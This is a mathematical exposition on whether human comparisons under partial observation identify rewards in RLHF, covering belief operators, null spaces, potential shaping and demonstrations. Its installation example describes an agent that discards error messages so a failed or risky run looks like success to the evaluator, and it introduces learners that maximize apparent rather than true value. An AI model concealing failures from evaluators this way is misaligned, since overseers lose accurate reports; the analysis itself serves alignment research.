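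The three-state example shows why the first and third rows differ. The null space of its belief operator consists of the vectors $(0, 4t, -5t, 0)$, so the return of $acc$ can rise by 4 if that of $bcc$ falls by 5. The returns of $ccc$ and $abc$ must stay the same. The reward of $c$ therefore cannot change, and if the reward of $b$ changes by $x$, that of $a$ must change by $-\gamma x$. The score of "occ" must also stay the same, so the reward of $a$ must change by $-0.8x$. Both conditions can hold for a nonzero $x$ only if $\gamma = 0.8$.

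When $\gamma = 0.5$, the two requirements on $a$ conflict unless $x = 0$. The ambiguity then contains only the zero function, so the comparisons determine every return up to a constant, even though the human cannot tell $acc$ from $bcc$. When $\gamma = 0.8$, the requirements agree, and adding $(4, -5, 0)$ to the rewards of $a$, $b$ and $c$ changes no comparison. The human's belief is the same in both cases. The learner can determine the returns at $\gamma = 0.5$ because the rewards of $a$ and $b$ also appear in the return of $abc$, which the human recognises.

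The second and third rows of the table describe the same changes at two levels. The return map $\Gamma$ carries the null space of $\mathbf B\Gamma$ onto the ambiguity, and sends to zero those rewards that cancel along every trajectory. The dimensions therefore add up:

$$\dim \text{null}(\mathbf B\Gamma) = \dim \text{null}(\Gamma) + \dim(\text{ambiguity})$$

The first term on the right exists even for a human who sees everything. Partial observation is responsible only for the second.

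### When the comparisons are enough

Corollary C.4 of Lang and colleagues relates four statements:

- (i) The null space of $\mathbf B$ contains only zero.
- (ii) The null space of $\mathbf B\Gamma$ contains only zero.
- (iii) The ambiguity contains only zero.
- (iv) The return function is identifiable from the comparisons.

Statements (iii) and (iv) are equivalent, and each of (i) and (ii) implies both. No other implication holds in general.

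Statement (i) implies (iii) because the ambiguity is part of the null space of $\mathbf B$. If (ii) holds and $G' = \Gamma R'$ is in the ambiguity, then $\mathbf B\Gamma R' = 0$, so $R' = 0$ and $G' = 0$. By the theorem, (iii) implies (iv). For the converse, assume (iv) and take any $G'$ in the ambiguity. Adding $G'$ to $G$ changes no choice, so $G'$ must be a constant by (iv). But $\mathbf B$ leaves constants unchanged and $\mathbf B G' = 0$, so the constant is zero.

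The environment that always goes from $a$ to $b$ and stops shows that (i) does not imply (ii). It has one trajectory, and a human who recognises it has the belief operator $(1)$, whose null space contains only zero. But raising the reward of $a$ by 1 and lowering that of $b$ by $1/\gamma$ leaves the return of that trajectory unchanged, so the null space of $\mathbf B\Gamma$ contains $(1, -1/\gamma)$. The return function is trivially identifiable, because with only one trajectory a single constant describes it completely, but the learner cannot determine how the return divides between $a$ and $b$.

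(ii) does not imply (i) either. The three-state example with $\gamma = 0.5$ already shows this, but Lang and colleagues give a more interesting example where the length of an absence from a state $s$ is evidence about the hidden state. The human recognises $s$ but cannot distinguish $s'$ from $s''$, which tend to last for different lengths of time. The human knows the policy and the dynamics. After a one-step absence from $s$, they believe with probability $p$ that the hidden state was $s''$. After a two-step absence, they think $s'$ and $s''$ are equally likely.

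Let $p = 0.8$. The learner can infer $0.2R(s') + 0.8R(s'')$ from the short absence and $0.5R(s') + 0.5R(s'')$ from the long one, both relative to the reward of $s$. These two different averages determine $R(s')$ and $R(s'')$ relative to the reward of $s$, even though the human has never told the two states apart. This would fail at $p = 0.5$, where both absences give the same average.

### The worst option can look best

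Sometimes the learner cannot resolve the ambiguity. Lang and colleagues give an example (C.31) in which an agent picks one of three options, $a$, $b$ or $c$, and the episode ends. Each trajectory is a single state, so returns equal rewards and every return function is time-separable. The human recognises $b$ but sees both $a$ and $c$ as "o".

Suppose that the human thinks $a$ and $c$ equally likely after seeing "o", and that the true rewards of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are −10, 5 and 2. The belief-based return of "o" is then (−10 + 2)/2 = −4. The null space of the belief operator consists of the vectors $(t, 0, -t)$, so any amount can move from $c$ to $a$ without changing that average:

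| $t$ | $R(a)$ | $R(b)$ | $R(c)$ | Belief-based return of "o" | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true) | −10 | 5 | 2 | −4 | $b$ |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | −18 | −4 | $a$ |
| −10 | −20 | 5 | 12 | −4 | $c$ |

The human prefers $b$ to "o" by 9 points in every row, so with $\beta = 0.2$ they choose $b$ 86% of the time whichever row is correct. A learner that picks the second row will recommend $a$, the worst option, and further comparisons will never correct this mistake.

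Option $a$ is best when $t$ is above 15, $b$ when it is between −3 and 15, and $c$ when it is below −3. Every option is therefore best under some reward function that fits the feedback perfectly. A different human belief changes how much the reward of $c$ must fall to offset a rise in the reward of $a$, but the feedback still doesn't determine which option is best. If the human were 90% sure that "o" meant $c$, raising the reward of $a$ by 20 would require lowering that of $c$ by only 2.2, and $a$ would again be best. The same adjustment works for any belief that gives both options some probability.

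### Potential shaping

Researchers knew that different rewards can explain the same behaviour long before they modelled what an evaluator could see. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can infer a cost function from the control that minimises it. One obstacle is that a constant reward makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour.

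Potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, is a less trivial ambiguity. Over an episode of $T$ moves, the additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent's reward includes a state's potential, $\Phi(s)$, added on arrival and subtracted on departure at the same discount. These terms cancel, except for one at the start and one at the end. The end term is zero if $\Phi$ is zero wherever an episode can end, and it shrinks to zero in an endless episode with $\gamma < 1$. The start term is the same for every policy because the policy doesn't affect where the agent starts. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

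For example, suppose an agent can go straight to a goal for a reward of 5, or go through a midpoint for a reward of 0 on the first leg and 8 on the second. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the direct route returns 5 and the detour returns 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4. Now suppose the midpoint has a potential of 8 and the other states have a potential of 0. The first leg's reward becomes 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4, and the second leg's becomes 8 − 8 = 0. The new rewards make reaching the midpoint look like the purpose of the detour, but the detour still returns 4, which is less than the direct route's 5.

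This guarantee fails if the episode stops at the midpoint, because the agent then collects the potential without having it subtracted later. It also fails if the discount factor changes, because the added terms no longer cancel. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the original rewards make the detour worth 7.2, more than the direct route's 5, but the shaped rewards still make it worth 4. An agent that learned the shaped rewards at $\gamma = 0.5$ would therefore wrongly choose the direct route at $\gamma = 0.9$.

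*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this problem is general. If a source of data cannot reveal potential shaping, it cannot guarantee the right optimal policy at a different discount factor, however small the difference, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next. Potential shaping is harmless when the discount factor and dynamics stay the same. In Example C.31, however, the learner goes wrong even in the same environment, because adding $(20, 0, -20)$ moves the returns of two options in opposite directions. Lang and colleagues see the essential difference as being that potential shaping leaves the intended behaviour clear, while the ambiguity they study means that information about what the human wants is missing.

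### Learning from demonstrations

Comparisons are only one kind of evidence, and someone who demonstrates a task leaves different gaps. Cao and colleagues consider an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus of $\lambda$ times the entropy of its action probabilities, which measures how unpredictable its next action is. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the one in the three-state example.) An agent with this *entropy regularisation* takes every action sometimes and better actions more often:

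$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\big[f(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb E\,V(s') - V(s)\big]\Big)$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $V(s)$ is the best value attainable from $s$, with bonuses included, and the expectation $\mathbb E$ is over the next state. An observer who watches for long enough learns the policy and the transition probabilities. Taking logarithms then gives

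$$f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb E\,V(s')$$

The observer could work out the reward from $V$, but can learn nothing about $V$ from the demonstrations. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function $v$ on states, exactly one reward function has $v$ as its value function and makes the observed policy optimal. The formula gives this reward. Its value function must equal $v$ because the largest gap between the two is at most $\gamma$ times itself, so the gap is zero because $\gamma < 1$.

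Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 reward values. The policy determines 30 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves 10 unknowns, one for each state. If two reward functions with value functions $v_1$ and $v_2$ explain the same policy, they differ by a potential shaping term with $\Phi = v_2 - v_1$, averaged over the next state.

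More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, but demonstrations under a second discount factor do. Let the agent in the routing example have an entropy bonus with $\lambda = 1$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the direct route is better by 1, and the agent takes it 73% of the time. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is worse by 2.2, and the agent takes it 10% of the time. Write $x$ for the direct route's reward minus the first leg's reward, and $y$ for the second leg's reward. The observer now has two equations:

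$$x - 0.5y = 1, \qquad x - 0.9y = -2.2$$

The solution, $x = 5$ and $y = 8$, matches the original rewards. The shaped rewards, with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, satisfy only the left equation. An amount common to both first moves remains unknown in this small example, because the agent never returns to the start.

Cao and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, observing an agent under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover the whole reward function up to a constant. If actions had no influence on the next state, for example, the agent would behave identically under every discount factor, so observing it under a second one would add no information.

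The same idea can help with partial observation. Suppose a second evaluator in Example C.31 has the same values as the first but is 90% sure that "o" means $c$. Relative to $b$, the first evaluator scores "o" at −9 and the second at −4.2. The only rewards that fit both scores are −15 for $a$ and −3 for $c$, again relative to $b$. The difference in beliefs is useful here, provided that the learner knows both beliefs and the two evaluators do have the same values.

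### One framework for all these cases

Skalse and colleagues introduced a way to compare such results, and Skalse and Abate develop it further. They treat a source of data as a function $f$ from reward functions to whatever a learner would observe with unlimited data, such as a policy or a table of choice probabilities. Two reward functions belong to the same cell if $f$ gives the same output for both. The division of all reward functions into these cells is called the *invariance partition* of $f$. The data can show a learner which cell contains the true reward function, but not which function in that cell it is.

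The intended use of a reward function also partitions the set of reward functions. If the goal is to find the best policies, reward functions with the same optimal policies share a cell. The data suffice for that use exactly when each cell of the data's partition fits inside a single cell of this one. A learner can then pick any reward function that fits the data.

Comparisons made under full observation determine the return function up to a constant. We can multiply that function by $\mathbf B$ and work out every choice the human would make under partial observation. Reward functions that produce the same comparisons under full observation therefore also do so under partial observation, so each cell under partial observation is a union of cells under full observation. This means that, even with unlimited data, a human's comparisons under partial observation never reveal more about their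 values than their comparisons under full observation would.

Demonstrations are harder to place in the same order. Potential shaping that gives two starting states different potentials changes the difference in return between trajectories that start there. Comparisons can reveal this change, but demonstrations cannot, because the agent does not choose its starting state. Demonstrations also cannot reveal what Skalse and Abate call *S′-redistribution*. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, raising the reward for one outcome by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. The demonstrator has no reason to act differently, but a person comparing finished trajectories would notice the change.

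Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of an entropy-regularised demonstrator determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The same holds for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who applies the Boltzmann rule to the best return attainable after each action. Skalse and Abate also prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ only by some combination of these two transformations and positive scaling. The behaviour of either noisy demonstrator is therefore enough to rank every policy in the environment where the demonstrator acts.

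A perfect demonstrator reveals less, for the same reason as a person who always picks the better trajectory. Someone who always takes the direct route shows that it is at least as good as the detour, but not whether the detour is worth 4 or −100. The learner can't even be certain of the full set of optimal policies unless the demonstrator takes each optimal action some of the time. If the demonstrator always takes the same one of two equally good routes, the learner cannot know that the other is just as good.

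The table compares these sources, assuming that the learner has the right model of the human and will use the reward in the same environment. The results for full observation and for demonstrations apply to endless episodes with rewards attached to moves, while those for partial observation apply to fixed-length episodes with rewards attached to states.

| Source of data | Changes in reward that it cannot detect | Enough to rank all policies? |
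|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons, everything visible | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and changes to impossible moves | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons, partial observation | Null space of $\mathbf B\Gamma$, plus constants | Not in general |
| Noisy demonstrations (Boltzmann or entropy-regularised) | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Perfect demonstrations using all optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Usually not, but enough to find the optimal policies |
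| Perfect demonstrations using only some optimal actions | Also some changes in which actions are optimal | No, and not always enough to find the optimal policies |

The "yes" for noisy demonstrations depends on exponential discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $\gamma^t$. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, with a weight such as $1/(1+t)$, and this can make them change their minds. In an example from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025), buying a gym membership has reward −1, exercising one step later has reward −16, and the benefit one step after that has reward 30. Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. Skalse and Abate prove that demonstrations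 from people who discount this way do not, in general, contain enough information to identify the right optimal policy.

S′-redistribution resembles the ambiguity from partial observation, since both shift reward between outcomes while preserving an average. The demonstrator averages over what might happen next, and the evaluator over what might already have happened. Whether the shift does harm depends on whether the agent can influence which outcome occurs. Suppose a fair coin decides the last state of an episode, and the evaluator knows the odds but cannot see how the coin landed. Adding 1 to the reward for heads and subtracting 1 from the reward for tails changes no comparison. It also changes no policy's value, because every policy faces the same coin. In Example C.31, the evaluator also gives two hidden outcomes equal odds, but the agent picks the outcome. A policy that always picks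 $a$ gets the full 20 points that cancel out in the evaluator's average.

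## What the observation kernel decides and what the policy prior decides

The belief operator $\mathbf B$ combines what the human could see with what they expected of the agent. Bayes' rule makes it possible to separate the two. Let $\mathbf O$ be the matrix with a row for each trajectory, a column for each log (observation sequence) and the entry $P(\vec o \mid \vec s)$ where they meet. Then

$$\mathbf B = \operatorname{diag}\big(1/B(\vec o)\big)\; \mathbf O^{\mathsf T}\; \operatorname{diag}\big(B(\vec s)\big)$$

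Here $\operatorname{diag}$ denotes the diagonal matrix with the given entries, $\mathbf O^{\mathsf T}$ is the transpose of $\mathbf O$, and $B(\vec o)$ is the human's prior probability of the log $\vec o$. Read from right to left, the formula multiplies each return by the prior probability of its trajectory, sums the results for each log, weighted by the probability that each trajectory produces that log, and divides by $B(\vec o)$.

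The matrix $\mathbf O$ does not depend on beliefs about the agent. The policy prior affects only the two diagonal matrices, and only through the trajectory prior $B(\vec s)$.

### How many directions are hidden

Lang and colleagues describe the null space of $\mathbf B$ for deterministic observations and, for one kind of noisy observation, show when it contains only zero. The derivation below includes both results as special cases.

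Suppose there are $N$ possible trajectories and the human gives each a positive prior probability. Every log then also has positive probability, so both diagonal matrices are invertible.

1. A return function $G'$ is in the null space of $\mathbf B$ exactly when $\mathbf O^{\mathsf T} \operatorname{diag}(B(\vec s))\, G' = 0$, because dividing by $B(\vec o)$ cannot turn a nonzero number into zero.
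2. Write $H(\vec s) = B(\vec s)\,G'(\vec s)$. The condition becomes $\mathbf O^{\mathsf T} H = 0$, which no longer involves the prior.
3. Each such $H$ comes from exactly one return function, $G'(\vec s) = H(\vec s)/B(\vec s)$. The null spaces of $\mathbf B$ and $\mathbf O^{\mathsf T}$ therefore have the same dimension.
4. $\mathbf O^{\mathsf T}$ has $N$ columns and the same rank as $\mathbf O$, so

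$$\dim \text{null}(\mathbf B) = N - \text{rank}(\mathbf O)$$

The observation kernel thus determines how many independent directions are hidden from the learner, and the policy prior determines which directions these are. Step 3 divides by the prior, so the return of a trajectory that the human considers unlikely must change more to cancel a given change in another trajectory's return. Under full observation, the case that Skalse and colleagues analysed, $\mathbf O$ is the identity matrix, so the dimension of the hidden space is $N - N = 0$. This count covers all return functions, and requiring returns to be discounted sums of state rewards can rule out some or all of the hidden directions.

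Each row of $\mathbf O$ sums to 1, so $\mathbf O^{\mathsf T} H = 0$ implies that the entries of $H$ sum to zero. We can therefore rescale any nonzero $H$ so that its positive entries sum to 1 and its negative entries sum to −1. The positive entries and the absolute values of the negative entries then define two lotteries over trajectories. The lotteries have no trajectory in common, and each log has the same probability under both. A hidden direction exists exactly when two such lotteries exist.

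The same full-rank condition appears in research on agents that must act without seeing the full state. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) points out that full rank guarantees that different mixtures of hidden states produce different distributions of observations, which is much weaker than requiring each observation to reveal the state. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, prove that under a quantitative version of the condition, a simple algorithm finds a near-optimal policy from a number of episodes that grows only polynomially. Without the condition, the number grows exponentially with the length of the episode in the worst case. But their agent can compute its reward from its observations, so the condition makes it possible to learn how the environment works, not what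 someone values.

Some models of this kind need no policy prior. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that holds Bayesian beliefs about hidden states and fits a reward to human preferences. The agent sees only noisy observations, and the learner has a record of the agent's actions, so the learner can update its beliefs using only the transition and observation probabilities. In Lang and colleagues' model, the human would still need a policy prior even if the log listed every action, because the agent sees the full state and its choice of action is evidence about that state.

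### Deterministic observations

Suppose the trajectory determines the log. Each row of $\mathbf O$ contains a single 1, and trajectories that produce the same log have identical rows. No two columns have a 1 in the same row, so the columns are independent and the rank equals the number of logs. The dimension of the null space is therefore the number of trajectories minus the number of logs. A group of $k$ trajectories that share a log contributes $k - 1$ to this dimension.

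By Proposition C.11 of Lang and colleagues, the null space of $\mathbf B$ contains nonzero vectors whenever two trajectories share a log. The proof does not use Bayes' rule. There are then fewer logs than trajectories, so $\mathbf B$ maps a larger space to a smaller one and cannot be injective, whatever the human believes.

Proposition C.25 uses Bayes' rule to describe what is lost. Among the trajectories that produce a log, the human's beliefs are proportional to the prior probabilities. A return function $G'$ is therefore in the null space exactly when, for every log $\vec o$,

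$$\sum_{\vec s \text{ with log } \vec o} B(\vec s)\, G'(\vec s) = 0$$

If only one trajectory produces the log, its return cannot change. If $k$ trajectories produce it, one can choose $k - 1$ of the changes freely, and the last one has to balance them. Let $B_{\vec o}$ be the list of prior probabilities for the trajectories with log $\vec o$, let $k_{\vec o}$ be the number of these trajectories, and let $B_{\vec o}^\perp$ be the set of all changes whose sum, weighted by these probabilities, is zero. Then

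$$\text{null}(\mathbf B) = \bigoplus_{\vec o \,:\, k_{\vec o} \ge 2} B_{\vec o}^\perp$$

The symbol $\bigoplus$ denotes a *direct sum*, which here means that one can choose a change for each group independently and combine them.

The installation example has eight possible trajectories and five logs, so three directions are hidden. An evaluator might know that CUDA installs half the time and think that, once the drivers are installed, the agent is equally likely to stop, to try CUDA openly, or to try it and discard any error. The same evaluator might also think that an agent is three times as likely to do nothing as to try CUDA without the drivers and discard the error.

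| Log | Trajectories that produce it | Prior odds | If the return of the first rises by 1, that of the other changes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Did nothing; tried CUDA without drivers and discarded the error | 3 : 1 | −3 |
| Driver confirmation only | Stopped after the drivers; CUDA failed and the agent discarded the error | 2 : 1 | −2 |
| Two confirmations | CUDA succeeded with normal logging; CUDA succeeded with errors discarded | 1 : 1 | −1 |
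| CUDA error only | Tried CUDA openly without drivers | – | No change possible |
| Driver confirmation, CUDA error | CUDA failed openly after the drivers | – | No change possible |

In the "two confirmations" row, the command that discards errors succeeds with no errors to discard, so the log looks exactly like that of a successful run that doesn't discard errors.

The policy prior affects the belief operator only through the odds within each row of the table. If the evaluator became more confident that the agent would install the drivers, but kept the same odds within each row, the belief operator would not change. For deterministic observations, a large part of the policy prior therefore has no effect on what can be learned from the comparisons.

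The environment also limits the effect of the policy prior. In the three-state example, raising the return of $acc$ by 4 meant lowering that of $bcc$ by 5 when the mean of $\lambda$ was 0.5, and by 9 when it was 0.9. The mean cannot exceed 1, so this reduction cannot exceed 10 under any policy prior. The limit exists because the human knows how often episodes start in $b$, whatever they believe about the agent.

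### Noisy observations

In Example C.30 of Lang and colleagues, the agent makes a single choice between $a$ and $b$. The observation indicates the right option with probability 2/3, and the human expects both options equally often, so

$$\mathbf O = \mathbf B = \frac13 \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf B^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The human never knows for certain which option the agent picked, but $\mathbf O$ has rank 2 and no direction is hidden.

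Let the true rewards be −1 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, and let $\beta = 1$. The human scores the observation that suggests $a$ at (2 × (−1) + 2)/3 = 0 and the one that suggests $b$ at (−1 + 2 × 2)/3 = 1. They therefore prefer the observation that suggests $b$ 73% of the time. From this frequency, the learner infers that the scores differ by 1, though it cannot find out their level. If it calls the scores $x - 1$ and $x$, applying $\mathbf B^{-1}$ gives

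$$2(x-1) - x = x - 2 \quad \text{for } a, \qquad -(x-1) + 2x = x + 1 \quad \text{for } b$$

The rewards differ by the correct amount, 3, for every value of $x$. The noise shrank the gap to a third of its size, and the learner used the known noise level to scale it back up.

Proposition C.13 generalises this example. If there are as many logs as trajectories and a Bayesian human gives every trajectory a positive prior probability, then the null space of $\mathbf B$ contains only zero if and only if $\mathbf O$ is invertible. This follows from the dimension formula, since a square matrix with $N$ rows is invertible exactly when its rank is $N$. The formula also covers cases with more logs than trajectories, where the null space contains only zero exactly when the rows of $\mathbf O$ are independent. Independence of the columns matters for a different problem, in which the learner doesn't know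 which log the human saw. Lang and Forré show similarly that, when people judge features, the ambiguity vanishes if their beliefs linearly cover the feature combinations that can occur.

A noisy view can therefore reveal more than a clean one that lumps things together. Take the three options from Example C.31, with rewards −10 for $a$, 5 for $b$ and 2 for $c$, and a human who expects each equally often. Compare two ways of observing them:

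- **Clean but coarse:** the human always recognises $b$ but cannot tell $a$ from $c$.
- **Noisy:** the observation names the right option with probability 0.4 and each wrong option with probability 0.3.

The coarse view leaves a hidden direction, because reward can move between $a$ and $c$ without changing their average of −4. The noisy view does not, even though a human with that view can guess the agent's choice correctly only 40% of the time, compared with two times out of three for the coarse view. The noisy view gives three scores, −1.9, −0.4 and −0.7, each a different mixture of the three rewards. The gaps between these scores are exactly a tenth of the true gaps, so multiplying by 10 recovers the differences of 15 between $b$ and $a$ and 3 between $b$ and $c$.

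With the coarse view, $a$ and $c$ always enter the human's score in the same proportion. With the noise, the proportion varies from one observation to another. The noise also makes individual judgements less reliable, but the learner doesn't need correct judgements as long as the mixtures differ in enough ways.

Noise still makes the reward harder to learn. With $\beta = 0.2$, a human with full observation prefers $b$ to $a$ 95% of the time, but a human with the noisy view prefers the observation that suggests $b$ to the one that suggests $a$ only 57% of the time. The learner needs many more comparisons to measure such a small preference, and any error in that measurement is then multiplied by 10. If the observation suggested each option with probability 1/3 regardless of the agent's choice, the rank would fall to 1 and the learner could infer nothing from the comparisons.

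### From single steps to whole episodes

Checking the rank of $\mathbf O$ directly is impractical when there are many trajectories, but checking a single step is often enough. Let $\mathbf K$ be the matrix of $P_O(o \mid s)$, with a row for each state and a column for each observation. If the rows of $\mathbf K$ are linearly independent, so are the rows of $\mathbf O$, for episodes of any length.

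To see this, note that independent rows mean that some matrix $\mathbf L$ satisfies $\mathbf K \mathbf L = \mathbf I$, where $\mathbf I$ is the identity. The probability of a log given a trajectory is a product over time steps, so the table for all sequences of states is the *Kronecker product* $\mathbf K \otimes \cdots \otimes \mathbf K$, the matrix of all such products. Kronecker products multiply factor by factor:

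$$(\mathbf K \otimes \cdots \otimes \mathbf K)(\mathbf L \otimes \cdots \otimes \mathbf L) = \mathbf{KL} \otimes \cdots \otimes \mathbf{KL} = \mathbf I$$

A matrix that can be undone in this way has independent rows. Some sequences of states may be impossible in the environment, but deleting their rows leaves the remaining rows independent. The columns for logs that can no longer occur are then all zeros, and deleting them doesn't change the rank. Lang and colleagues use a similar Kronecker argument in their Lemma C.8, but for pairs of logs instead of successive time steps.

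For the machine with the unreliable status log, the rows of $\mathbf K$ are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), which are independent. Over two steps, $\mathbf O$ is

| Trajectory | ok, ok | ok, error | error, ok | error, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working, working | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Working, broken | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Broken, working | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Broken, broken | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

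Every entry is positive, so every trajectory is possible given any log. The rows are still linearly independent, so unlimited comparisons of the four logs determine all four returns up to a constant. If a broken machine never recovers, the "broken, working" row disappears and the other three remain independent.

Independent rows of $\mathbf K$ at each step are sufficient but not necessary for $\mathbf B$ to lose nothing. Suppose an agent picks $a$ or $c$, both of which show "o", and the next state always reveals which one it picked. The rows of $\mathbf K$ for $a$ and $c$ are identical, but each trajectory has its own log, so $\mathbf B$ still loses nothing. Similarly, for environments with more states than observations, Liu and colleagues require only that the next several observations together distinguish the states.

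### Why different distributions are not enough

One might expect the learner to recover all the rewards whenever every state produces a different distribution of observations. Remark C.15 of Lang and colleagues shows that this is wrong. An agent picks one of three states, and the observation probabilities are

$$\mathbf O = \frac18 \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 3 & 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

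The rows all differ, but the bottom row is the average of the other two, so state 3 produces the same distribution of observations as a fair coin toss between states 1 and 2. The matrix has rank 2, so the null space of $\mathbf B$ has dimension 3 − 2 = 1. As in Example C.31, every return function is time-separable, so the learner cannot identify the rewards.

The two lotteries give $H = (1, 1, -2)$. Dividing by the prior gives the hidden direction:

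| Prior over the states | Belief after observation 1 | After observation 2 | After observation 3 | Hidden direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (4, 2, 3)/9 | (2, 4, 3)/9 | (1, 1, 1)/3 | (1, 1, −2) |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | (8, 2, 3)/13 | (4, 4, 3)/11 | (2, 1, 1)/4 | (1, 2, −4) |

With the uniform prior, the human's belief in state 3 is the average of their beliefs in states 1 and 2. Raising the rewards of states 1 and 2 by 1 and lowering that of state 3 by 2 therefore changes no score. For instance, observation 1 gives 4 + 2 − 2 × 3 = 0. The other prior makes state 1 twice as likely as either of the others, so its reward needs to change only half as much relative to theirs. Each prior leaves exactly one direction of reward change hidden, because the observation probabilities are the same in both cases.

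Since the directions differ, combining comparisons from two people with these priors would remove the ambiguity, as it did for the two evaluators in Example C.31.

Another remedy is to let the human observe the same state more than once. Lang and colleagues note that infinitely many independent observations would identify the state, because each state has a different observation distribution. In this example, two observations are enough to remove the ambiguity. A coin toss between states 1 and 2 produces observation 1 twice in a row with probability (1/4 + 1/16)/2 = 10/64, while state 3 does so with probability (3/8)² = 9/64. The coin is tossed only once, so both observations come from the same state and are more likely to agree. This rules out $(1, 1, -2)$, the only candidate for $H$, so the null space contains only zero.

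Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight*, prove a general result of this kind for agents that learn to act. After each episode, their learner receives extra observations of the hidden states it passed through, like a player who reloads a saved game to look again. If the states' observation distributions differ by at least some fixed amount, enough observations per state make the rows independent. But repetition does not help when two states have the same distribution. Similarly, rereading the installation log does not help an evaluator detect a discarded error that the log never mentions. Guo and colleagues also prove that some environments remain exponentially hard to learn with any finite number of extra observations.

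### Trajectories that the human rules out

All of this assumes that the human gives every possible trajectory a positive prior probability. If they give a trajectory zero prior probability, its posterior probability is also zero, whatever the log shows. Its column in $\mathbf B$ then contains only zeros, so its return can take any value without affecting a score.

Let $\mathbf O_+$ contain only the rows of trajectories with positive prior probability. Each excluded trajectory adds one free direction, and the dimension formula applies to the others. If the human saw only logs that they considered possible, the total is

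$$\dim \text{null}(\mathbf B) = N - \text{rank}(\mathbf O_+)$$

Removing rows can lower the rank but never raise it, so the policy prior can now affect how many directions are hidden as well as which ones.

With deterministic observations, the number of hidden directions often stays the same when the human rules out a trajectory. Suppose the evaluator in the installation example does not know that an agent can discard error messages. They take a log with only a driver confirmation as proof that the agent stopped, and score it at 1. Previously, the returns of stopping and of a concealed failure could change only together, in the ratio 1 to −2. Now the return of stopping is fixed, and the return of a concealed failure can take any value. Either way, one direction is hidden among the trajectories that produce this log. The number rises only if the human rules out every trajectory that could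 have produced a particular log.

Noisy observations give less protection. In Example C.30, both returns are identifiable for any prior that gives $b$ a positive probability, however small, but not when the probability is zero:

| Prior probability of $b$ | Difference between the two scores | How often the human prefers the observation that suggests $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.388 | 59.6% |
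| 0.01 | 0.044 | 51.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

In theory, a probability of 0.01 is sharply different from 0, but a learner with a finite number of comparisons would struggle to tell 51.1% from 50%. A human who is nearly certain that the agent won't pick $b$ therefore reveals almost as little about $b$'s reward as one who is completely certain.

A policy prior excludes a trajectory only if every policy that the human considers possible gives it zero probability. If the human gives any positive weight to a policy that takes every action some of the time, the prior excludes no trajectory. A human who is certain of one policy may exclude many. In the three-state example, a human who is sure that $\lambda = 1$ gives $abc$ zero probability, because they think the agent always moves straight from $a$ to $c$.

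If this human then sees the log "ooc", which only $abc$ can produce, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero, so it gives no answer. The main theorem still applies because it allows any fixed belief, but the human's expectations no longer determine that belief. If they accept the only possible explanation, they give $abc$ probability 1, and the learner can infer its return from their comparisons. If they decide that the log is faulty and the trajectory was really $acc$, their comparisons don't constrain the return of $abc$.

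## What the ambiguity does to the learned policy

A learned policy can go wrong for two reasons. A naive learner treats the human's judgement of a log as a judgement of what really happened. An aware learner correctly models what the human sees and believes, but may still choose the wrong reward function from those that fit the comparisons.

### A learner that ignores partial observation

Standard RLHF assumes that the human saw everything. If each trajectory produces only one log, unlimited comparisons lead the naive learner to what Lang and colleagues call the *observation return*, up to a constant:

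$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec o} P(\vec o \mid \vec s)\,(\mathbf B G)(\vec o)$$

The observation return of a trajectory is the average score the human gives to its logs. Trajectories with the same log have the same observation return, however different they really are. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's true value and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for its apparent value, the average observation return of its trajectories. Reinforcement learning maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $J$.

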